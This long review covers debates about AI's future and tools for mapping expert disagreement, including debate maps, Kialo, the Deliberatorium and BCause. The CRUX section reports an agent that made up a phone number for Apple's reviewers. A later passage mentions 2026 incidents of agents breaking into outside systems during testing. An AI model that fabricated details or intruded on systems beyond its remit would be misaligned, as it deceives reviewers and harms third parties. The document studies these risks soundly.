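A reader asked in a comment on the essay what evidence in the next two or three years would move each side most. The essay has only a partial answer. In a footnote, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. They also accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is in use within a decade. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan gave an earlier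 and more concrete test, saying he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

*AI 2027* names no such observation. But its forecasting model relied on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, so slower growth in those measurements would presumably move its predicted dates later.

The agreement about the next few years makes the dispute harder to settle, because an event that both sides expect can't show which of them is right. Suppose a panel member starts out undecided between the two views. If one side had given benchmark saturation a 90% chance and the other 80%, seeing it happen would move the member only from 50% to 53% in favour of the first. Full automation of AI research by 2030 would be far more informative. If the first side gives it 40% and the second 4%, seeing it would move the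 member to 91%, and not seeing it would move them to 38%. (All these probabilities are invented.)

The authors promised to keep working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures early. Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped to launch CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks and closely studies what they do. Its team has "a range of expectations about the future of AI", according to AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the paper that introduced the project, has 18 authors, none of whom wrote *AI 2027*. In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed human help once, when it lost track of where some credentials were, and it made up a phone number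 for Apple's reviewers.

A later experiment is closer to the main dispute. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the people who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. This fits the view that the bottleneck moves to the part of the work AI can't do. It's weak evidence against *AI 2027*, though, because that report predicts full automation in the future and two papers are a very small sample. A panel would learn more if the experiment were repeated every six months.

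### Revisions in 2026

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. When the scenario was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median year for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031. By the time of the joint essay, the medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, partly because of events and partly because they had improved their model. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. A feed of AI Futures Project posts includes another update, dated 10 November 2026 and titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title suggests a much bigger change than the one in August, though it doesn't give a median.

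Kapoor and Narayanan's side has changed its position less. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. As evidence, he compared AI models released over about two years. Their accuracy had risen dramatically, but their reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

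In the same keynote, Narayanan explained why even recursive self-improvement might not change his mind. The term could mean that a language model proposes many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". Or it could mean that AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community. He thinks a company could achieve some form of self-improvement in the lab without getting superintelligence, because many obstacles are outside the lab. For example, clinical trials of a new medicine often take 10 to 15 years.

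This makes the footnote in the joint essay less useful as a test. If a company announces next year that its AI has built its own successor, the announcement could seem to confirm *AI 2027*, but Narayanan could put it at the harmless end of his range. Before any such announcement, a panel should ask both sides exactly what would count.

### A report with more than 100 contributors

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mark where experts differ instead of waiting for every expert to endorse every sentence. One key finding concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible: "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." They add that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because they would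 be so severe.

They attribute the split to disagreement about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Loss of control would require all three to go wrong, so these work much like linked premises on an argument map. But the wording doesn't specify how many people "some" and "others" refer to, or which of the three accounts for most of the disagreement.

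The report treats the dispute between the two camps similarly. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically as AI speeds up AI research. Both camps could accept that statement without changing their views. The chapter on jobs is more informative because it traces economists' disagreement partly to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

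The writing team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. An advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU gave only technical feedback. Senior advisers, companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and civil society groups also commented on drafts, and the writers used the comments where they thought appropriate. Kapoor was in the writing group, Narayanan was a senior adviser and Lifland was an informal reviewer, so both camps contributed, though not equally. The report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio.

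Its evidence also stops at December 2025, so its finding that current AI systems lack the capabilities for loss of control predates the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside systems during testing.

### What the signatures are worth

Each side of the joint essay could veto a description of its own view, so a panel can quote the essay to either camp and expect them to accept it. This is an advantage over the preset worldviews in Herrington's tool, which the people concerned never endorsed, and over claims attributed to "some experts", which no particular expert has to defend.

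But people can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Kapoor and Narayanan regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, while the *AI 2027* side sees it as something that current work in the labs is leading towards. All five agree that AI will be a "big deal", but admit that this is hard to formalise. The headings are also stronger than the text below them. The heading of point 7 is a ban on AI making important decisions, without exception, but the text applies only to current AI, and in a footnote the *AI 2027* side allows for handing over responsibilities to systems rigorously shown to be safe. An organiser who copied only the 11 headings into a briefing paper would overstate the agreement to the panel.

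The two camps also don't represent everyone in the debate. Both accept point 10, for example, which someone who wants to halt AI development would probably reject.

A veto can also remove useful material. If one side proposed a policy and the other refused to sign it, readers of the finished essay wouldn't know, even though a panel might want to ask about that very policy. Organisers who commission a joint statement from two experts could ask them to keep a list of every point they dropped, who objected, and why.

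## Debate maps published for general readers and policymakers

A joint statement requires opponents willing to write one. Most debate maps for the public or policymakers come instead from third parties, who collect and arrange what the opponents have already said. The table compares four such formats with a plain-text list. Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022), in *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, tried out a format designed for government advice. The list is *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop.

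| Format | What a reader sees | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Horn's wall maps | Seven printed charts of short argument summaries joined by arrows | Horn's team, from published work | Nobody, once it is in print |
| Kialo | An online tree of pros and cons under one thesis | Registered users | Users propose changes, and a debate's moderators accept or reject them |
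| The Society Library | A database of claims, shown as a map or as a document that unfolds | Staff, now with help from language models | Staff |
| Hahn and colleagues' pilot | A map of four scientific papers | The researchers | In the full scheme, the scientists on the map could ask for revisions |
| AI Impacts' list | Numbered premises followed by counterarguments | AI Impacts | AI Impacts, on its wiki |

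### Seven charts on whether computers can think

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, Horn (1998) imagined Turing returning to ask how the debate stood, and noted that nobody could have pointed him to an overview.

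Horn's team spent years making a debate map. They read more than 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by over 380 authors, according to team member Yoshimi's *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004). They sorted the arguments into 77 regions with titles such as "Can Computers Be Creative?". The map's seven charts each measure three feet by four, according to Open to Persuasion's *Can computers think?* (2007).

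Most regions start from a focus box, which summarises the position in dispute. The position is often attributed to no one, because many people attack it but hardly anyone spells it out. Arrows lead from the box to the replies, and a symbol on each arrow shows whether the reply supports, disputes or reinterprets the position. In a chain of rebuttals, each argument attacks the one before it, and the arrows run from older arguments to newer ones, in reading order. Argument maps usually do the reverse, with each attack arrow pointing at the argument being attacked.

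Yoshimi gives three conditions for putting a dispute on the map. The reply's conclusion must contradict something in the argument it attacks, the reply must be relevant, and its author must have meant it as a reply. To test relevance, the mapper turns the original argument into a question and checks whether the reply tries to answer it. Suppose someone argues that a computer can think if it passes the Turing test, which requires it to seem human in conversation. The reply "Computers can't think because they can't be creative" isn't relevant, because it doesn't address whether passing the test is enough.

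Most chains of replies had fewer than five or six moves, and those in which every reply passed the relevance test rarely got past a fourth round. After that, people had usually changed the subject. A panel listening to two experts debate could apply the same test after each reply.

The team had to make compromises to print the maps on paper. To keep the arrows from crossing, they let each argument dispute only one other. An argument that disputed several others had to appear several times, reworded for each. The team also squeezed the chains of arguments together to fit seven charts. Yoshimi admits that this largely lost the formal structure of the debate, which was a main reason for drawing the maps.

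Horn lists 11 rules for choosing arguments. The team used only published arguments, and when several people had made the same point, it took the earliest or best-known version. It left out tentative arguments, nitpicking and the most difficult technical material, but kept a few outrageous claims for fun. To guard against misreading, the team kept its summaries close to the authors' own words. Horn doesn't mention asking the authors to check them. If an author had changed their mind without publishing the change, the map still showed the old view.

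These rules suited a debate that took place in academic journals. Much of the argument about AI risk takes place in blog posts and their comments, and Horn's rules would leave a lot of it out because he excluded electronic forums as too ephemeral.

The maps include no verdict because Horn wanted readers to judge the arguments themselves. He hoped the maps wouldn't even reveal the mapmakers' opinions, though he admitted that placement and emphasis required interpretation. Many students found the lack of a verdict frustrating, and many scholars who saw the maps asked, "So, what's the answer?" A graduate student told the team that the maps would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year, mostly by showing how one article related to the next.

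### Kialo's trees of pros and cons

Kialo, a commercial website launched in 2017, is one of the few mapping tools to have reached a large audience. Users add pros and cons beneath a thesis, and each of those can have its own pros and cons. They can also vote on how much a claim matters to the one above it. The votes reflect the opinions of the users who took part, so a panel shouldn't treat them as expert judgement.

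Kialo Edu, the version for schools, has a debate on the thesis that AI does society more harm than good. The first three claims on the "pro" side are that AI frees people from routine work, that it drives innovation, and that it personalises services. All three are reasons to reject the thesis. The contributors probably took "pro" to mean "in favour of AI", an easy mistake when the thesis is about harm. A moderator could quickly move the claims, but until then a reader who counts the pros will count these three as support for the thesis.

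Hahn and colleagues call Kialo robust and appealing, but say it simplifies the structure of arguments so much that it leaves little flexibility. Its data and software are also closed, which makes it harder to use for official advice. DebateGraph, which CNN used in several episodes of *Amanpour*, handles large debates by showing one idea at a time with its nearest neighbours. It also lets a claim connect to several others instead of arranging all claims in a tree.

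### The Society Library

The Society Library is an American non-profit that collects claims from articles, podcasts, videos and images, including sources that Horn would never have considered. Its founder, Jamie Joyce, describes the method in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076*. Analysts first list a debate's main topics, such as waste, safety and cost for nuclear power. They then collect material on each topic and break it into claims. This usually reveals subtopics, for which they repeat the process.

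Each claim has its own entry, where a reader can find the quotation it came from, an archived copy of the source, and other ways of expressing the same idea, such as simpler wording or a video. The entry also links to the arguments for and against the claim. The library never marks a claim true or false, but it labels claims for which analysts found no evidence and claims that nobody has checked yet.

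Joyce says the library has 22 methods for countering its analysts' biases. In one of them, an analyst who finds a claim writes down its opposite and then builds the strongest case for that opposite. The library's search tools also draw on sources from across the political spectrum. Several people look at the same content, but at the time of the interview the library had only planned, not introduced, a formal measure of whether independent analysts label it the same way.

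The library would include flat-Earth arguments and the replies to them in a collection about the Earth. Critics on Twitter objected that presenting such ideas alongside well-supported ones lends them undue weight. Joyce answered that the counterarguments and labels provide context. But the library, which had promised equal "inquiry" into all points of view, did change the word to "scrutiny".

Being this inclusive can help analysts notice claims early. In March 2020, analysts working on COVID-19 noticed claims about hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, two drugs that later became politically important in the United States, but they couldn't keep tracking the claims because the project had only a small grant. Horn's rules would probably have excluded the same claims until an established outlet published them.

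The library presents its debate about Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, both as a conventional map and as an ordinary-looking document. Readers of the document can click on a sentence to open the arguments behind it, so they only need to follow up the sentences they doubt. The map took thousands of hours to make by hand, according to *Mapping policy issues with debate graphs*, which Joyce posted with an apology for the messy data. Few citizens' panels could pay for that much work. The library also builds decision-making models for city councils and public officials, according to Deep Tech Week's *The Society Library*.

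In the same post, Joyce wrote that the team was now automating its maps with language models and search agents, and linked to work on AI alignment as an example. The post gives no error rate. If the automated maps keep a quotation and an archived source for each claim, an organiser could check a sample in an afternoon. But checking quotations wouldn't reveal which arguments the software had missed.

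### A map and a poll for policymakers

Hahn and colleagues started their project because of the pandemic, when governments needed advice from many disciplines at once. The usual process relies on a few prominent experts, who may struggle to describe evenhandedly a debate they have taken part in. The researchers wanted to give policymakers a map of the evidence along with a poll of the wider field. They propose eight steps:

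1. Find the relevant literature.
2. Mark the individual arguments in it.
3. Transfer them to a machine-readable template.
4. Build the map.
5. Invite the proponents of each theory to comment or add material.
6. Ask the wider research community to vote and comment.
7. Combine the votes.
8. Publish the map and the results together.

The pilot covered only the first four. It concerned an almost 30-year dispute in psychology about whether people naturally process uncertain information as frequencies, such as "40 out of 100", instead of as probabilities, such as 0.4. The answer affects how a government should explain the risks of a disease or vaccine.

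The researchers chose four papers to represent different kinds of contribution. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 paper started the debate. Brase and Hill ran a new experiment that bears on its assumptions, so their paper represented empirical disagreement. Girotto and Gonzalez mainly reviewed other work to make a conceptual point, so theirs represented theoretical disagreement. McDowell and Jacobs reviewed the whole debate.

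The report includes only one map, of the 1995 paper, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of disagreement would look side by side. The researchers strongly preferred generic links such as "supports" to finer categories, which leave more to the analyst's judgement. On a map with generic links, an objection to an experiment has the same kind of link as an objection to a theory. A panel needs to tell them apart, so an organiser could label each box with its type of claim and leave the links generic.

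The analysts did not have enough time or people to map the whole literature, and even single papers were difficult to map. They could easily identify each paper's conclusion but not the structure of the argument for it. For the 1995 paper, each analyst worked alone, and then they met to discuss their differences. They argue that even a moderately complex text usually has no unique structure to discover, so a map should be judged by whether it is adequate for its purpose.

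The researchers also had to decide how much detail to include. An experimental result depends on the design, the data and the statistics, and each of those could have its own box. They suggest leaving such details out until somebody disputes them. They copied the original wording, and the only changes they allowed were cuts marked with an ellipsis. This limits the mapper's influence, but lay readers then have to read the language of a psychology journal. The Society Library's entries avoid that problem by putting a simpler version next to the quotation.

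The software also had to change to handle two uses of citations. In "bananas are yellow (see Smith 2000)", the citation offers further support for a claim, while in "Smith argued that bananas are yellow", it identifies the source of the claim. The researchers concluded that a project like theirs still needs a developer.

The poll would follow a model from the University of Chicago, where a panel of economists rates a statement and can add comments. The public can see each economist's answer and the totals. In the new poll, researchers would rate their confidence in each competing theory and the strength of individual pieces of evidence. For AI risk, the hard part would be deciding who belongs to the field. AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates in the 2022 tournament, so the choice of voters could determine the result.

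### Ten arguments in plain text

AI Impacts' list needs no software and no notation. Each argument has a few numbered premises and at least one counterargument.

| Argument | In brief | One counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable AI agents with goals that conflict with human welfare. | Competence may not outweigh every other form of power. |
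| Second species | AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals. | Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them. |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions, so people will hand most of them over. | Superior software hasn't generally disempowered its users. |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to steer. | AI may also speed up the ways people take part. |
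| Human non-alignment | AI may empower some people to create a future that others would find catastrophic. | Human values may be reasonably similar. |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and widen access to them. | Developing a technology doesn't make its use highly likely. |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, so powerful ones may do enormous unintended harm. | The harm may not be large enough to threaten humanity. |
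| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that leave everyone worse off. | Its effect on competition isn't clear. |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks. | Electricity has large impacts too. |
| Expert opinion | Median estimates among relevant experts are often between 0.4% and 5%. | None of these groups is known to be good at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. |

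For eight of the ten, AI Impacts also names people who have discussed the argument favourably. According to a footnote, one contributor was 80% confident that each person would have endorsed the argument at the time. The list names no supporters of the counterarguments, so an organiser looking for witnesses would find many who are worried but would have to look elsewhere for sceptics.

The list doesn't rate the arguments, but a related AI Impacts wiki page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, does. The page, which is marked as unfinished, describes the second species argument as "somewhat suggestive" but apparently not valid, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. It concludes that the evidence appears to point to a substantial risk, though no single argument is conclusive. A panel given only the list wouldn't learn that its publisher has taken a position.

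Readers could vote on whether they found each argument compelling. When members of an online forum voted on the same arguments, expert opinion came out as the least compelling, which surprised one member. Others replied that expert opinion gives someone who already knows the subject no reason to expect danger. The voters chose to take part, so the result can't be generalised to the public or to experts.

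The question was also ambiguous. A commenter on AI Impacts' post complained that the list doesn't distinguish possible catastrophes from likely ones. The commenter had judged whether each argument made catastrophe likely, and often voted no. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, higher than most of the expert medians on the list, could vote no for the same reason. A forum member suggested asking instead what probability of catastrophe a person would give if they had seen only the argument in question. The answers would be easier to compare, but nobody could simply combine them, because several of the arguments describe the same danger in different terms.

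AI Impacts has also run a large survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 5–10% chance of causing extinction, depending on how the question was framed. The survey doesn't show which arguments led respondents to their estimates, and the reader polls measure only how appealing people find each argument. Hahn and colleagues propose a poll in which the same people would be asked about both the arguments and the conclusion.

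### The second species argument as a tree and as a chain

In AI Impacts' version, the second species argument has four steps:

1. People dominate other species mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. Therefore a new species with better abilities than people would dominate them in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate people.

A separate list then gives three counterarguments. The first is that people may owe their dominance to culture, which lets them share and store knowledge, rather than to individual intelligence. The second is the argument about elephants and beetles. The third is that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent.

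On Kialo, a user might arrange all this as follows:

- Thesis: AI will dominate people.
  - Pro: A species with better abilities than people would dominate them.
    - Pro: People dominate other species mainly because they think and coordinate better.
      - Con: They may owe their dominance to culture.
    - Con: Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them.
    - Con: Most colonised countries eventually became independent of more powerful ones.
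  - Pro: AI will in effect be a species with better abilities than people.

Unlike the plain list, the tree puts each objection under the claim it disputes. It also shows that half of the third counterargument, "Powerful countries don't wipe out weaker ones", doesn't fit under any stated claim. This half is consistent with AI dominating people, but it is a reason to doubt that they would die out. It is therefore an objection to a fifth step, from domination to existential catastrophe, which the argument never states. A panel could ask a worried expert to supply that step.

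But the tree doesn't show that the two main pros depend on each other. Someone certain that AI won't be anything like a species should reject the whole argument, but would still see the first pro in place and could vote it highly important. The tree also leaves out the names and dates.

On a map like Horn's, all four steps would go in one box with an author and a year. The earliest version that AI Impacts names is Nick Bostrom's, from 2015. An arrow labelled "is disputed by" would lead to the elephant objection, and another might lead to a reply, for example that elephants can't plan and coordinate on a large scale. Readers could follow the exchange in order and see which side replied last. Because the premises stay together, nobody could treat one as a complete argument, but readers would have to work out which premise the elephant objection counts against. The point about powerful countries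 contradicts none of the four steps, so it would fail Yoshimi's first condition and have to start a new chain.

Horn's rule against tentative arguments would cause more trouble. AI Impacts describes the objection about culture as "plausibly" true, and in many of its other counterarguments it claims only that something is unclear. It states most of the arguments for risk as claims about what AI "will" do. A mapper who applied the rule strictly would keep most of the arguments for risk and drop many of the replies, even though a reply can cast doubt on a premise without proving the opposite. Organisers who use the list could ask a sceptical expert to restate each objection as firmly as the expert is willing to defend it.

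## Whether lay people can read, build and use the maps

A map is useless to a citizens' panel that can't follow it. Members might only have to read a map, or they might have to learn to draw one or build one together as they talk. These are separate abilities, and researchers have tested them on different people with different tasks. Most participants were students, and none were members of a citizens' panel.

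### Reading a map

*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three experiments with first-year university students. The students heard a 50-minute lecture introducing argument mapping, and later studied an argument and took a recall test. The test sheet had claims from the argument with "because" or "but" underneath, and students had to fill in the missing reasons and objections.

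In the first experiment, 131 students had ten minutes to study 30 claims about whether computers can think, taken from Horn's wall charts. Some read them as ordinary text and others as a map. In a lecture hall, map readers averaged 8.0 out of 28 and text readers 5.8. Among students who worked alone in a booth, the averages were 6.2 and 4.3. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation (an effect size of d ≈ 0.5), so the average map reader did better than about 69% of text readers.

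The results for comprehension were much worse. Students had to decide whether each of 12 of the claims supported or opposed the root claim that computers can think. Guessing would give six right answers on average. Text readers got just over seven right and map readers about six and a half, a difference that wasn't significant. So the map helped students remember claims but didn't help them work out which side the claims were on. A panel needs comprehension more than recall, because members can look at the page again.

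One possible reason is that each link on a map only connects a claim to the next one up. An objection to an objection supports the root claim, so a reader has to follow both links to see which side it's on. Dwyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as that students had too little time or training, or that students who expected a test memorised the claims without trying to understand them.

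In the second experiment, 286 students had 15 minutes to study either 30 or 50 claims about whether aggression has a biological cause. Students took the same 12-question recall test regardless of how many claims they had studied, and took it again a week later.

| Average recall score out of 24 | 30 claims, text | 30 claims, map | 50 claims, text | 50 claims, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 7.8 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
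| A week later | 6.3 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Students remembered more from the short text than from the long map, so leaving out 20 claims helped more than mapping all 50. The map's advantage over text was smaller with 50 claims (1.2 points) than with 30 (3.1 points), though that difference could be due to chance. After a week, map readers no longer did significantly better than text readers. Only 199 students took the second test, and nearly half of those who had read the long map did not return, so the average for that group is especially uncertain.

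In the third experiment, 136 students read a text about gun rights and then had 20 minutes to work on it. One group copied 12 of its claims into the blank boxes of a map, another copied them into an indented outline, and a third summarised the text on an empty page. The groups scored 9.4, 7.8 and 4.8 out of 24 respectively. The comparison with the summaries isn't quite fair, because the other two groups were given most of the structure. The difference between the map and the outline wasn't statistically significant, though with about 50 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest advantage for the map. Even so, an organiser who can only produce an indented list probably won't lose much.

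The recall test may have favoured maps, since the words "because" and "but" are also typical labels for the links on a map. Students with better verbal reasoning remembered more in all three experiments, while spatial reasoning was related to recall in only one. Panel members who struggle with dense prose will probably also struggle with maps whose boxes are full of it.

The small maps in these experiments had thirty claims, and even the best group got less than half the available marks. The MTAIR map is far larger. An organiser should probably keep the page for members to about a dozen boxes, though these experiments included no map that small.

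### Learning to draw one

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a Princeton University seminar in which first-year students spent 12 weeks turning philosophy texts into maps. Each week they had a three-hour class and spent another five and a half hours on problem sets, for a total of about 100 hours. Instructors commented on the draft maps, which students revised before handing them in.

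Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, and the researchers mainly looked for people who had wanted a place but hadn't got one. At the start and end of term, both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right at the end than at the start, and the comparison group got 0.5 more (d = 0.71). The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and people who start lower tend to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage to about 1.5 questions.

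The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from a philosophy lecture course, who had the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know who was in which group gave the seminar students higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding (d = 0.87 overall).

These large gains may not come from the maps. The comparison students didn't get an equivalent 100 hours of small classes and personal feedback on analysing arguments without diagrams, so Cullen and colleagues can't separate the effect of mapping from that of good teaching. The choice of test also matters, since gains in other studies were three times as large on a popular critical thinking test as on the LSAT questions. A lighter course may still help with writing. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) reports a significant benefit from relatively minor changes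 that added diagrams to a college writing course.

A citizens' panel has more varied members and less time than these classes. The Princeton students were about 18, had got into a very selective university, and worked on mapping for a whole term. People chosen by lot vary widely in age and education, and some may not have written an essay for decades. A panel that met for four full weekends, at seven hours a day, would have 56 hours for everything, little more than half of what the students spent on mapping alone. The evidence Davies and colleagues cite for mapping practice comes from university students and intelligence analysts, so it doesn't show how well panel members would learn. Organisers shouldn't expect them to become good at drawing maps during the panel.

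### Building a map together

The Deliberatorium, designed by Mark Klein at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a website where hundreds of people can build one map. It follows Rittel's scheme, with "ideas" instead of positions, and users can also argue for or against each other's arguments. Each post must make a single point and go in the right place on the map, and it should not repeat a point already there. Moderators check every post before other users can see it. They can move a post or fix a wrong label themselves, but for anything more complicated they write to the author and explain how to correct it.

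In 2012, Klein and other researchers tested the site with an online community of supporters of Italy's Democratic Party, who were discussing how to reform the electoral law. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, by Klein, Spada and Calabretta, describes the test as, to their knowledge, the first evaluation of large-scale mapping to include a systematic comparison with a web forum.

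Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly divided 640 people into four groups of 160. For three weeks, two groups used the Deliberatorium and two used a forum that looked similar. Of these people, 373 logged in at least once and 194 posted something. The average age was 48, two-thirds were men, and 58% had continued their education beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians. The participants were more like the general public than Princeton students are, but they had all volunteered and supported the same party.

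| | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators' work during the discussion | 3 hours | 42 hours |
| Work afterwards to organise the contents as a map | 160 hours | None |
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half as many as on the map | More than twice as many as in the forum |

Map users were no more likely to drop out, although the researchers had expected the extra effort of using a map to drive people away. The 42 hours of moderation come to two hours a day on average, and the moderators did most of it in the first week, while users were still learning the rules. The forum took less work until the researchers tried to organise what people had written. So the map saves time only if somebody would otherwise have to sort through the forum afterwards. That may be true for a political party with hundreds of people online, but a panel of 40 in one room, with someone taking notes,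 might never need those 160 hours of sorting.

The forum's 290 ideas included repetitions, which the Deliberatorium's rules were designed to prevent. *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms* (Quinto, 2020) analysed who replied to whom and found that the forum had more redundant ideas and a few very central speakers, while the map did more to connect people from different subgroups. Repetition may not explain the whole difference in the number of ideas, because map users may also have kept new ideas to themselves to avoid searching for the right place or waiting for a moderator. None of these figures measures how good the ideas were, or whether anyone understood electoral reform better at the end.

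Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate*, found that forum users were more active than map users and had a better opinion of the collaboration. But map users made fewer self-referential arguments, and they viewed and rated other people's posts more often. Klein, Spada and Paulson (2023), in *From shouting matches to argument maps*, describe the same trial more favourably. They agree that users found the map less intuitive and fluid, but they report a similar level of engagement, more interactions and a more respectful tone. Calabretta (2014), in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, also reports no significant change in activity.

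These accounts probably differ because they are based on different measures of activity. Someone who reads and rates 20 posts without writing any is very active by one measure and inactive by another. The lower opinion of the collaboration is still a concern for a panel, because its members have to write recommendations together. The respectful tone may not carry over either, because panel members don't all support the same party.

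### When software draws the map

BCause is a discussion website from the Open University in Britain. Its designers wanted to organise people's arguments without making the conversation feel unnatural. In Anastasiou and De Liddo's *BCause* (2023), they report an experiment with 216 paid online workers in 12 groups of 18. Each group used one of four versions:

- a plain stream of messages, similar to WhatsApp
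- posts sorted into positions and arguments for or against them
- the sorted version, with a slider for agreement and cards with questions for reflection
- all of this, plus a button for replying directly to someone's post

Afterwards, participants rated how engaging the discussion was and how well they could make sense of it. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the four versions on any of the 20 questions. Anastasiou and De Liddo find this reassuring, since the extra structure could have overloaded people. But with only 54 people per version and a strict test for significance, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers also relied on participants' ratings of their own understanding and didn't test it.

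People did interact with more of the other participants in the structured versions, averaging 4.3 connections in the fullest version and 2.7 in the plain one. This is encouraging for a tool meant to reduce the social drawbacks, but it comes from three discussions per version. It also doesn't show that the tool reduced polarisation, as the researchers claim it did, because they counted connections and didn't measure whether people's opinions moved apart.

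*BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025) presents the newer version, which lets people talk instead of building the map themselves. The software sorts a transcript of the conversation into issues, positions and arguments, and proposes a map for a moderator to correct. The moderator chooses how many positions to extract for each issue (3 to 10), how many arguments to extract for each position (1 to 4), and the balance between supporting and opposing arguments. A panel could use this without learning any notation. The moderator would still have to compare the map with what people said, and Anastasiou and De Liddo acknowledge that this could overload moderators. They leave a rigorous evaluation to future work.

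Elguendouze, Anastasiou and colleagues (2025), in *AM4DSP*, tested how accurately software can do this kind of sorting. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses something or finds something that isn't there. On posts people had typed into BCause, the best model scored 0.89 for telling positions from evidence and 0.90 for telling support from attack. A transcript is harder because nobody has divided it into separate posts. The best score for finding claims and premises in a mixture of debates, essays and online writing was 0.77. On transcripts of American presidential debates, the best score for deciding how two claims or premises are related was 0.69.

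The software was therefore less accurate on the task a panel would need it for. The researchers chose small, free models to keep running costs down, and the much larger models available in 2026 may well do better. Elguendouze and colleagues write that the software's effect on the quality of human deliberation has "yet to be evaluated".

### An evening on AI risk at Harvard

The closest evidence on AI catastrophe comes from a public event that didn't use a map. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers.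 For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

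| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the topic before.) The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The figure for experts depends on only two people who changed their answers.

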